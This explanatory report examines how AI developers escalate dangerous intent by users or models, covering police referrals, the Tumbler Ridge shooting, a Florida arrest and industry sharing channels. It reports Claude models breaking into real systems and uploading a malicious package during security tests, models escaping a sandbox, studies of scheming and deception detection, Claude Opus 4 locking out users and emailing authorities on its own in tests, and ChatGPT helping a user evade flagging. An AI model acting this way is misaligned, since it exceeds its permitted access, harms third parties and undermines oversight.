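# Escalation and information sharing when an AI system or its user shows dangerous intent

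## Who sees the warning signs and who can act on them

Escalation means passing a warning sign about an AI system or its user to someone with the authority or means to act on it. A user might describe a planned attack to a chatbot, or a model might deceive the people who run it or break into systems its operators had put off limits. The developer, the company that trains the model and usually runs it, is often the first to see such a sign but can seldom judge it fully or stop the harm alone. Other companies, police forces, health services and governments have much of the missing information and most of the legal power.

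A referral is a disclosure about a particular user that an AI developer makes, on its own initiative, to the police or another body that can act. OpenAI's referrals have increased quickly. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, by July 2025. At that time OpenAI made roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in that quarter alone. OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from more users, better detection or a lower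 threshold for referral.

### The user case and the model case

The warning sign may come from a user who reveals, or seems to reveal, a plan to do serious harm. Cheon and colleagues describe a case from September 2026 in which a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and she was arrested on a charge of making written threats.

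When the danger comes from the model rather than its user, the warning sign is the model's own conduct. Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic called the incidents serious but found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. They therefore do not count as scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the people responsible for the system intend.

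Reporting a suspicious user puts that person's privacy and liberty at risk, while the developer is a bystander to whatever the user may be planning. If the a model itself is the suspect, the developer built it and may lose customers or face lawsuits by disclosing the problem. The two cases can also overlap. When a criminal directs a model to attack a network, the log of the model's actions is the main evidence about the criminal.

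Dangerous intent has to be inferred, whether it is an AI system's or a user's. Reviewers infer a user's intent from words, and similar words can lead to different decisions. Mint reports that OpenAI contacted law enforcement about a Tennessee pupil whose chats looked like preparation for an attack on a school. But OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities about a Texas teenager who spent hours having ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school, and who uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since, but this is little evidence of what he intended, because a fantasy and an abandoned plan can leave the same record.

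Developers infer a model's intent from its behaviour, and the word "intent" here makes no claim about a mind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that many explanations can fit one transcript. They want to identify strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A trained reflex can produce the same misleading output, and so can role-play when the prompt sets up a fictional scene. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case contradicting an earlier answer is not a lie. They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door without needing to go out. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to the garden. To find out, one has to vary the owner's reaction and watch what the dog does.

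Developers can run that kind of test on a model. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript with the evidence altered. In the original run, the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this in its first account, in July. In the reruns, however, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had stated. No one can run this test on a teenager by repeating the same evening with one message changed, but a police officer can visit the teenager at home.

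### What each party can see and do

Different parties hold the evidence and the power to act on it. The table includes deployers, which are companies or public bodies that use a model in their own products or work, such as a school with a tutoring tool.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations, account patterns, model logs | Ban a user, restrict or shut down a model, make a referral |
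| Deployer | The customer's identity, the local context | Speak to the person, cut off access, stop using the model |
| Other developers | The same attacker or the same flaw on their own systems | Ban the attacker there, search their own logs, repair safeguards |
| Police and health services | A person's history, earlier visits, access to weapons | Visit, search, arrest, treat |
| Regulators and governments | Patterns across companies, if companies report them | Demand information, warn others, coordinate an emergency response |

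A developer can see many conversations but knows little about the context of each. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools that automatically flag activity for review. Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time because, as OpenAI admits, the automated systems may miss intent or nuance. OpenAI can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

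Some dangers are visible only across many users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that certain harms build up gradually over long use and that the user may not notice them. It proposes monitoring whole populations of users, with written escalation procedures and identifiable people who are accountable for them.

The developer knows little about a user's life outside the conversation. Before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had the suspect's chats about gun violence, while police had made several mental-health visits to a home where the authorities had once removed firearms, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat violators and to connect distressed users with support in their own communities, both of which involve things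 a company can't see well from its own data.

Police can also approach the developer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. These requests start with the state's suspicion, whereas a company makes a referral because of its own. OpenAI made more referrals in the following quarter than it received content requests in those six months.

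Cheon and colleagues point out that a plan may continue elsewhere after a company blocks the user's account. If it continues on a rival's chatbot, the rival is the company that can see it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company disrupted malicious operations and then shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Other developers also matter when the danger comes from a model, because a fault in one company's tests may exist in another's. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it encouraged other laboratories to review their own records.

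However, a company can hold records of an incident without having read them. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a January break-in that the company identified only in August. Even a complete scan would have shown only part of what happened, because an outside partner had built the test environments and the organisations whose systems the models entered had their own evidence.

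Regulators and governments could in principle compare incidents across the industry, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that no actor monitors real-world scheming incidents across all AI models. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts that users had posted publicly on the social network X. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The figures are good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but because people choose what to post, they don't reliably show how often it happens per conversation.

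### Sharing, reporting and response

These parties may share information for different reasons, and a channel that suits one reason may suit another badly. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains this most carefully. It is a brief dated 12 May from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing, direction, purpose and actors.

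Information sharing is continuous. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings with one another, mostly by choice, to learn and to prevent harm. The Forum's members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. Incident reporting begins only after a defined event. A company formally notifies an authority within a set period, usually because a law or order requires it, and this gives the authority oversight of the industry. Incident response happens in real time once somebody has identified an incident. The affected company's teams lead it, with outside help where needed, and exchange whatever information is needed for containment and repair.

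Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that disables a model's safeguards. Warning other developers is information sharing. If an attacker uses the prompt to cause a legally reportable harm, notifying the regulator is incident reporting. Blocking the prompt and repairing the damage are incident response.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against merging voluntary information sharing with mandatory incident reporting. If speaking openly in a sharing group triggers a duty to report, companies will say less. This would most reduce sharing about near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and false positives (alarms about someone or something that posed no real danger). Other companies can learn a good deal from both, but neither will usually meet the bar for a formal report. The Forum would leave them to voluntary channels and define reportable incidents narrowly and precisely.

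This account of how companies behave is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and on lessons from other industries. The Frontier Model Forum does not measure how much sharing a reporting duty would suppress, and its members are among the companies that such duties would bind. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. It also cautions that deadlines can force companies to report before anyone has found the cause, and Anthropic's experience gives this some support. In July, the company quickly described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but its fuller study in September found misalignment. Still, the early notice let other developers start looking.

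A police referral fits none of the three categories neatly. It resembles incident reporting because a company makes one after a particular event, and the information goes one way, to an authority. But US law generally lets the company decide whether to make a referral in an emergency, and the referral is about a person who may have done nothing.

### From flag to feedback

Whatever the channel, a warning has to pass through a chain of steps before it can prevent anything:

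1. Flag. An automated system marks a conversation, an account or a model's action for review.
2. Review. People examine the flagged material in context.
3. Decision. Someone with authority dismisses the matter, restricts the user or model, or chooses to tell an outside party. For users, the referral threshold is the level of evidence and urgency at which the developer makes a referral.
4. Disclosure. The developer selects what to send and sends it.
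5. Receipt. The recipient works out what the message means, whom it concerns and who should handle it.
6. Intervention. Somebody acts, for example by visiting a person, treating a patient, closing a security hole or shutting down a model.
7. Feedback. Word of the outcome returns to the people who flagged, reviewed and decided.

The order of disclosure and intervention is least fixed when the danger comes from the model, because a developer can stop its own model before telling anyone. If a user is the danger, the developer can act directly only on the user's account, so physical intervention has to wait until the developer discloses the threat and someone who can intervene receives the report.

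Cheon and colleagues break the police route into five stages (conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use) and ask at each stage what has changed since the user typed the words. At detection, the purpose shifts from answering the user to looking for risk. At review, a member of staff reads the text. At referral, the police receive it, perhaps with account details, and afterwards the purpose may shift again, from preventing harm to punishing the user. Cheon and colleagues want a fresh justification for moving a conversation this far from its origin, so a sound reason for telling the police does not automatically justify a prosecution. They start from the position that companies should use conversations only to produce replies unless they can justify more. They openly present this as a normative choice, and a reader who starts by giving public safety more weight will find some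 of their conditions too strict.

Feedback is the step with the least public evidence. Cheon and colleagues read the policies of six US companies, none of which states that it notifies users after a referral. They also cite Theodore Christakis, who found that companies largely do not disclose their criteria, volumes and error rates. A developer that never hears what the police found cannot tell a false positive from a prevented attack, and has little evidence to use when it adjusts its threshold.

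### The four questions of proportionality

A disclosure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, reveals no more than needed and does not harm more than it protects. The idea comes from the law on when a state may limit a person's rights. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *A Matter of Trust* draws a test of necessity, proportionality, effectiveness and minimal intrusiveness from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 Canadian Supreme Court case. In the United Kingdom, *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* restates four similar requirements from a 2013 case: an important aim, a rational connection to it, no less intrusive measure that would suffice, and a fair balance. Applying such tests to a private company's decision about disclosure is an analogy, but they cover the right considerations.

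In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot on Tuesday that he has bought petrol and will burn down his former employer's warehouse on Friday night, when two guards will be inside. His account also contains a year of messages about his divorce and his health.

- Does disclosure serve a legitimate aim? Protecting the guards' lives is one. Sparing the employer embarrassment would not be.
- Is it necessary? Closing the account would leave him with the petrol and the plan, whereas the police can find him and guard the building.
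- Does it reveal no more than needed? The police need the threat, the place, the date and whatever identifies him. They do not need the messages about his divorce.
- Does it cost more than it protects? An unannounced police visit could do real harm if he was not serious, but two lives and a fixed date weigh more.

If the same sentences had appeared in the ninth chapter of a crime novel he had been drafting for months, the second and fourth answers would change, and the proper next step would be a closer review. The same questions apply to a suspect model, although the interests at stake differ. A full transcript of a model's break-in may contain strangers' records and a working method of attack. A developer might reasonably give an investigator the whole transcript, but give other developers only what they need to find and fix the same vulnerability.

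## How a flagged conversation becomes a police referral

OpenAI's practice of reporting users to the police became widely known in August 2025, when the company described it midway through a long post about ChatGPT and mental health. The company wrote that when users planned to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers who could ban accounts, and that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Al-Sibai collected the objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many readers argued that armed officers often make a mental-health crisis worse. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would locate a user, and how it would stop "swatters", people who make threats in someone else's name so that armed police raid that person's home. A public defender worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often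 write about crimes and need confidentiality to do so.

In April 2026, two months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI published a fuller account. It lists more stages than the August post, including a deeper investigation and advice from mental health and behavioural experts, but gives few details about any of them. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised this lack of detail at the time.

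### Detection

The process starts when one of OpenAI's tools flags what a user types or uploads, or how the account behaves. The tools include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless, and reasoning models, which can work through a longer passage before producing a judgement. Blocklists contain items the company has already decided to catch, and hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files.

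Hash-matching works well for images of child sexual abuse because many are copies of files investigators already know. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. A plan to attack a school has no earlier copy to match, so detecting it depends on tools that classify content by its meaning. These tools can miss real plans and flag harmless conversations.

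OpenAI acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests danger. A tool that scores each message separately will miss that pattern, and so can miss a plan that no single message reveals. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise such signs over long conversations, but it has published no figures on how often the training succeeds.

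The tools can also overwhelm reviewers with false positives, because real plans are so rare. Suppose that 10 conversations out of 10 million contain a real plan for violence, and that a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Reviewers then receive about 10,000 flags, of which nine are real. At five minutes each, reading them takes more than 830 hours, a full eight-hour shift for over a hundred people. These numbers are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. A stricter classifier would produce fewer false positives but would probably miss some of the nine real plans.

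### Review by a person

OpenAI says reviewers read flagged exchanges in context, using secure systems with limited access to user information. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation.

However, they cannot ask the user questions or hear a tone of voice. They also see only a user account, and the conversation may not show that somebody has borrowed a phone or is typing threats under a false name. Swatting is therefore hard to rule out at this stage, and the April account does not mention it.

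The other weakness is time, because OpenAI reserves referrals for harm that seems imminent. A warning about harm planned for the next day is useless if it waits two days in a queue. The August post described the team as small, and the April one refers only to "trained personnel". Neither gives the number of reviewers, the hours they cover or how long a flag usually waits, so an outsider cannot tell whether a person would see a message sent at 3 a.m. within a few hours.

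### Investigation and decision

Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Such criteria are meant to make different investigators weigh the same factors in the same way. OpenAI has not published its list, but it says the criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without ever stating the target, means and timing of an attack. That flexibility leaves more to judgement, and the company consults its mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

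Someone has to decide how much risk justifies a call to the police, even when experts help interpret the conversation. Mint, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The lawyers, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

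Both groups were partly right. Investigators read the worst conversations every day, but they are less likely to see what a mistaken police visit does to a family. Lawyers may think harder about that harm, but they also have to protect OpenAI, whose interests may differ from those of a possible victim. The April account does not identify who decides when the two groups disagree.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, detection and review worked, but the decision about police referral went wrong. OpenAI employees read descriptions of gun violence spanning several days, saw them as a sign of possible real violence and argued for alerting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. According to a lawsuit by British Columbia, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, OpenAI had identified the account eight months before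 the attack. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today.

That decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI's leaders also declined to report the Texas teenager, and no known violence followed. A single outcome can't show whether a rule for making such decisions is good. The company would have to follow many cases to find out, including the ones it chose not to report.

### Ban, referral, dismissal and appeal

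If OpenAI finds a serious enough breach, it aims to revoke the user's access immediately. In October 2026 it also announced milder measures. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically in the more serious cases, and that repeated episodes may lead to a temporary suspension. Automatic endings work at any hour, but they only stop the chatbot from helping and don't put anyone in touch with the user or a possible victim.

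A ban can make the danger harder to follow, because the user learns that somebody has noticed and the company loses the messages that might have shown whether the plan was advancing. This is a reason to decide on a referral before or when the account is closed. OpenAI does not say which it does first.

When OpenAI makes a referral, its investigators have to choose which parts of the record to send. In two known cases, the police seem to have received only one side of the conversation. In one, a Florida man had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI gave two months of his chats to federal agents, who passed them to the local sheriff. The Daily Wire quotes the Palm Beach Post's report that the logs contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague outbursts.

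Rijo describes the other case, that of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only what he typed.

The chatbot's replies can change what the user's words mean, because they may show that it set up a fictional scene or urged the user on. In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly advised the teenager where to enter the building and what to say when the police arrived. Anyone who read only the boy's messages would not know that ChatGPT had played along, and would miss the evidence against OpenAI's product. A developer has an interest in leaving out the replies, so a rule that lets it choose freely what to send is a poor one. Sending less does protect privacy,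 and the user's own words are usually the best evidence of a plan. For an emergency visit, the user's threat and identity may be enough. But before a prosecutor relies on the chats, someone independent of the developer should see both sides.

There is no record of dismissed cases outside the company, so if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a threat and nothing happens, probably nobody will learn of the mistake. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. As Rijo points out, the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to include, and it has not committed to publishing the number of bans or of chats it ends automatically.

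Users can appeal enforcement decisions, and OpenAI says it reviews the appeals to confirm the outcome. An appeal can restore a user's access, but it can't take back information already given to the police. The April account describes no separate way to contest a referral, and a user who hasn't been told about a referral wouldn't know to contest it.

### Why self-harm follows another route

In the August post, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, because people tell ChatGPT unusually private things. The April account describes a separate route for these cases. ChatGPT shows users at risk of self-harm the details of local crisis services, encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency help. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents in rare cases, but the person at risk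 usually has to call for help.

There is a good case for this, because a police visit can frighten or injure someone in a crisis, and people who expect one may stop confiding in the chatbot or in anyone else. But a person who has chosen a method and a time for suicide may be in greater danger than most of the people a violent user threatens. It would often be better to alert an ambulance service or a crisis team than the police, but the developer would need a way to reach one in the user's town.

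The distinction is also hard for the first reviewer to make. Some people plan to kill others and then themselves, and a message about a new gun and a last chance could fit either route.

### The Florida arrest

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a Florida woman over her messages to Claude. According to the arrest report, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that early the next morning she mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and, because of their severity, passed them to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. According to Business Today, the reviewer had judged the threat credible.

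Deputies identified the user and detained her at her home in Bonita Springs without incident. Court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September, four days after the first message. The published accounts do not give the date of Anthropic's referral, so it is unclear how much of the four days passed before the referral and how much the sheriff's investigation took.

Sheriff Carmine Marceno said that his office had to take any threat made with AI seriously, and that users should understand they are never truly anonymous (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). He also told WINK News, a local broadcaster, that the woman said she used AI like a "diary". She denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers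 the charge, for 2 November.

Nearly all of this comes from the police, including the description of Anthropic's review, because the company had not commented publicly on the case when the press reported it in October. That description matches what Anthropic has published about its safeguards in general.

The word "diary" matters legally as well as morally, because people write diaries for themselves and a threat usually has an audience. The woman is charged under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers a threat that someone sends or posts in a way that another person may view. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that she wanted the sheriff to read her messages, and the first people known to have read them were Anthropic's reviewers. A court could hold that their access is enough, since the company's policies tell users that staff may see their conversations. Anthropic's monitoring would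 then help turn a private statement into a crime. A court could also decide that the legislature did not intend the statute to cover this kind of message.

An earlier conviction does not settle the point. The Florida man who wrote about his former girlfriend pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats under the same statute, and received eight years' probation. His plea left such questions untested, and he had also been terrorising the woman outside the chat. Before the statute was applied to chatbot conversations, three legal experts in WINK News' *felony or free speech* (2022) called it poorly written and said it lacked elements needed to protect constitutional rights. By then, the Lee County Sheriff's Office had used it to arrest more than 50 children since 2016.

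The referral is easier to defend than the charge. The user had named a target and mentioned a new weapon. A reviewer could not tell from the conversation whether the gun existed, but deputies could find out. A visit might have answered the question without a felony prosecution, but Anthropic does not control what a sheriff does with its information. The arrest shows that the police believed they had grounds to hold her, not that the alarm was correct.

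Tom's Hardware describes two other Claude conversations that reached the police that summer. In San Antonio, the FBI alerted the police to questions about shooting at a nearby elementary school, and officers arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him. Because the threat was against its own chief executive, Anthropic had a natural reason to act quickly, but also a reason to want a second opinion from outside the company.

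### What other developers publish

Anthropic's public documents outline its process. According to Tech Times UK, specialised classifiers check for particular violations in real time, and people also review cases. Separate policies set the conditions for telling the police. Anthropic's privacy policy of September 2026 allows it to disclose data to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its policy on government requests is narrower, making an exception to the usual legal process only for emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death.

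Anthropic's figures do not show how often it reports users either. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but Tom's Hardware notes that the report does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own. The zero therefore does not rule out emergency disclosures that the authorities did not request.

Google's long-standing policy on government requests lets the company give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, so Google, unlike OpenAI, does not distinguish between harm to others and harm to oneself. The policy covers Google's services in general and does not describe how staff would review a conversation with the Gemini chatbot.

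Some of the secrecy that Christakis found across the industry is reasonable, because a person planning an attack could use an exact list of triggers to avoid detection. But an attacker could do little with the number of reviewers, the median time from flag to decision or the share of escalated cases that end in a referral, and the public could learn a good deal from those figures about whether the process works.

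### When the model itself would make the report

In the process described so far, software flags a conversation and people decide what to do about it. The chatbot itself does not contact anyone. A model with access to email or other tools could in principle write to the authorities without going through those people.

Anthropic saw this happen in tests of Claude Opus 4 and described the tests in the system card, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. Testers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it in the prompt to take initiative or act boldly. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found what looked like fraud in a clinical trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug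 Administration. Earlier Claude models had done similar things less readily.

The scenarios were artificial, and a model in an ordinary chat has neither those tools nor those instructions. But companies do give agents email accounts and broad instructions, so the tests are relevant to real products. The wrongdoer in the tests was often the organisation that had deployed the model, rather than a user, and a deployer that is committing fraud will not escalate the evidence against itself.

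The best argument for letting a model report is that it may be the only witness without a stake in the fraud. It also reads both sides of a conversation as they happen, at any hour and without a backlog. If a human accountant found falsified safety data and management ignored every warning, many people would think the accountant was right to go to the regulator.

But an accountant can usually check much more than a model can. The model has only the files and messages it is given, and Anthropic warned in the system card that the model could act wrongly if that information was incomplete or misleading. A swatter could invent a crime and let the model call the police. The break-ins of 2026, in which Claude models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation, show how badly a model can misjudge its surroundings. A mistaken accountant makes one false accusation, but a faulty disposition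 in a widely used model could produce thousands, and no police force has a procedure for receiving them.

In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic says that Claude should, for now, basically rule out reporting to outside parties without authorisation. Anthropic accepts that such a report could be right in principle if the misconduct is severe and other options have failed. But it thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not built the support such reporting would need. It concedes that this may depart from what an exemplary professional would do. Claude can still object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened to it.

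That last option keeps much of the benefit. A model could send both sides of a worrying conversation, and its reasons for flagging it, straight to the developer's reviewers, and a person would decide whether to call the police. Reviewers would still have to be on duty to read it. This option would help less against a dishonest deployer, who controls what the model can reach and is unlikely to give it a channel outside the company.

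## Where the threshold for telling the police should lie

A reviewer who receives a worrying conversation from a classifier or the chatbot itself has to judge whether the evidence justifies calling the police. In the best-documented case, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 but did not report her. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

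In June 2025, an automated system flagged scenes of gun violence that Van Rootselaar had described to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some of them urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it, and the company only banned the account. A spokeswoman later said a referral would have required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

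The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees who wanted to call the police also spoke of an imminent risk, while the leaders applied what a spokesperson called a "higher threshold". The two groups seem to have meant different amounts of evidence by almost the same words.

Van Rootselaar's first account was banned because she had asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall, according to a Mother Jones article summarised in CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). She soon moved to a second account. Most of what the public knows about it comes from one reporter, who reviewed parts of her chat history for a later Mother Jones article, *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). ChatGPT advised her there on how to avoid being flagged again, and she began to present violent requests as fiction.

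In September 2025 she asked how to test a gun part. A week later she uploaded a photograph of one she had made at home, with her name on it, and ChatGPT complimented her. She came back some weeks later because the part was failing, and in December she asked about a rifle accessory. In other sessions she discussed explosives and suicide and asked for stories about mass shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then answered when she asked again.

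OpenAI did not respond to Mother Jones' questions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the logs with narrow redactions, so others may soon be able to check the magazine's account.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. She killed eight people in total. Some sources, including *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026), give nine dead, apparently because they include Van Rootselaar. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*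 (2026).

The day after the attack, OpenAI staff met a British Columbia government representative to discuss a possible Canadian office, at a meeting arranged weeks before. On 12 February the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that, according to the province, OpenAI told nobody in government that it might hold evidence about the shooting. The public learned of the June decision not to alert the police from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in a local newspaper in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

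Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the household and had once removed guns from it, yet she still obtained weapons. She attacked her family and the local secondary school, so a warning that focused on the mall might have sent officers to the wrong place.

The most valuable part of a referral would have been the information identifying her, because an officer could have used it to read the chats alongside any police record of the household, which OpenAI's reviewers could not see. Other companies also held relevant information. She had built a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. US prosecutors also allege that James Cody Bryant, of Washington State, gave her advice and money during the six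 months before the attack, and that the two talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, a referral in June would have reached the police before most of that planning.

### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February, two days after meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, said that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She said the company would now refer the June account to the police because, under its more flexible criteria, a user need not have stated the target, means and timing of an attack.

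The man in the warehouse example revealed all three elements: a building, petrol and Friday night. Few attackers will reveal that much. A rule that requires all three will mostly catch people who are careless or want to be stopped, and it will miss anyone who uses the chatbot for only one part of a plan.

However, O'Leary kept the word "imminent", which makes the new threshold hard to understand. In June 2025 the attack was almost eight months away. If "imminent" means within a few days, OpenAI's leaders were right that the danger was not imminent, and anyone applying the same rule strictly would conclude the same today. For the June account to qualify now, OpenAI's staff must read the word more loosely, or must no longer be reassured when a user doesn't say when they will act.

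Asking whether harm is imminent makes sense when someone keeps watching the person. A psychiatrist who hears a vague threat on Monday can see the patient again on Thursday, and may not need to call the police unless waiting has become dangerous. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account and lost sight of her. A company in that position should instead ask whether serious harm is likely enough, at any time before someone else would notice the danger, to justify telling someone now.

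OpenAI's public wording reveals little about where its threshold lies. In autumn 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described a rule that let reviewers report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. In April 2026, OpenAI described its standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording had barely changed, but by then the company was willing to refer a case it had earlier declined to refer.

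O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts on its criteria "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the new criteria took effect. If they were in place before 10 February, the June account already met them while there was still time to act, and OpenAI had not gone back to it.

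A company that lowers its threshold should therefore apply the new one to recent closed cases, starting with those its own staff disagreed about. That list would be short compared with everything its software has flagged. After the shooting, OpenAI was asked to re-examine earlier cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The contacts were clearly needed, since OpenAI had to get the province's help to reach the RCMP two days after the massacre. The company already had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. An independent account of the June decision may take longer, because the company has gone to court to contest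 the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Ten test cases and 200 referrals

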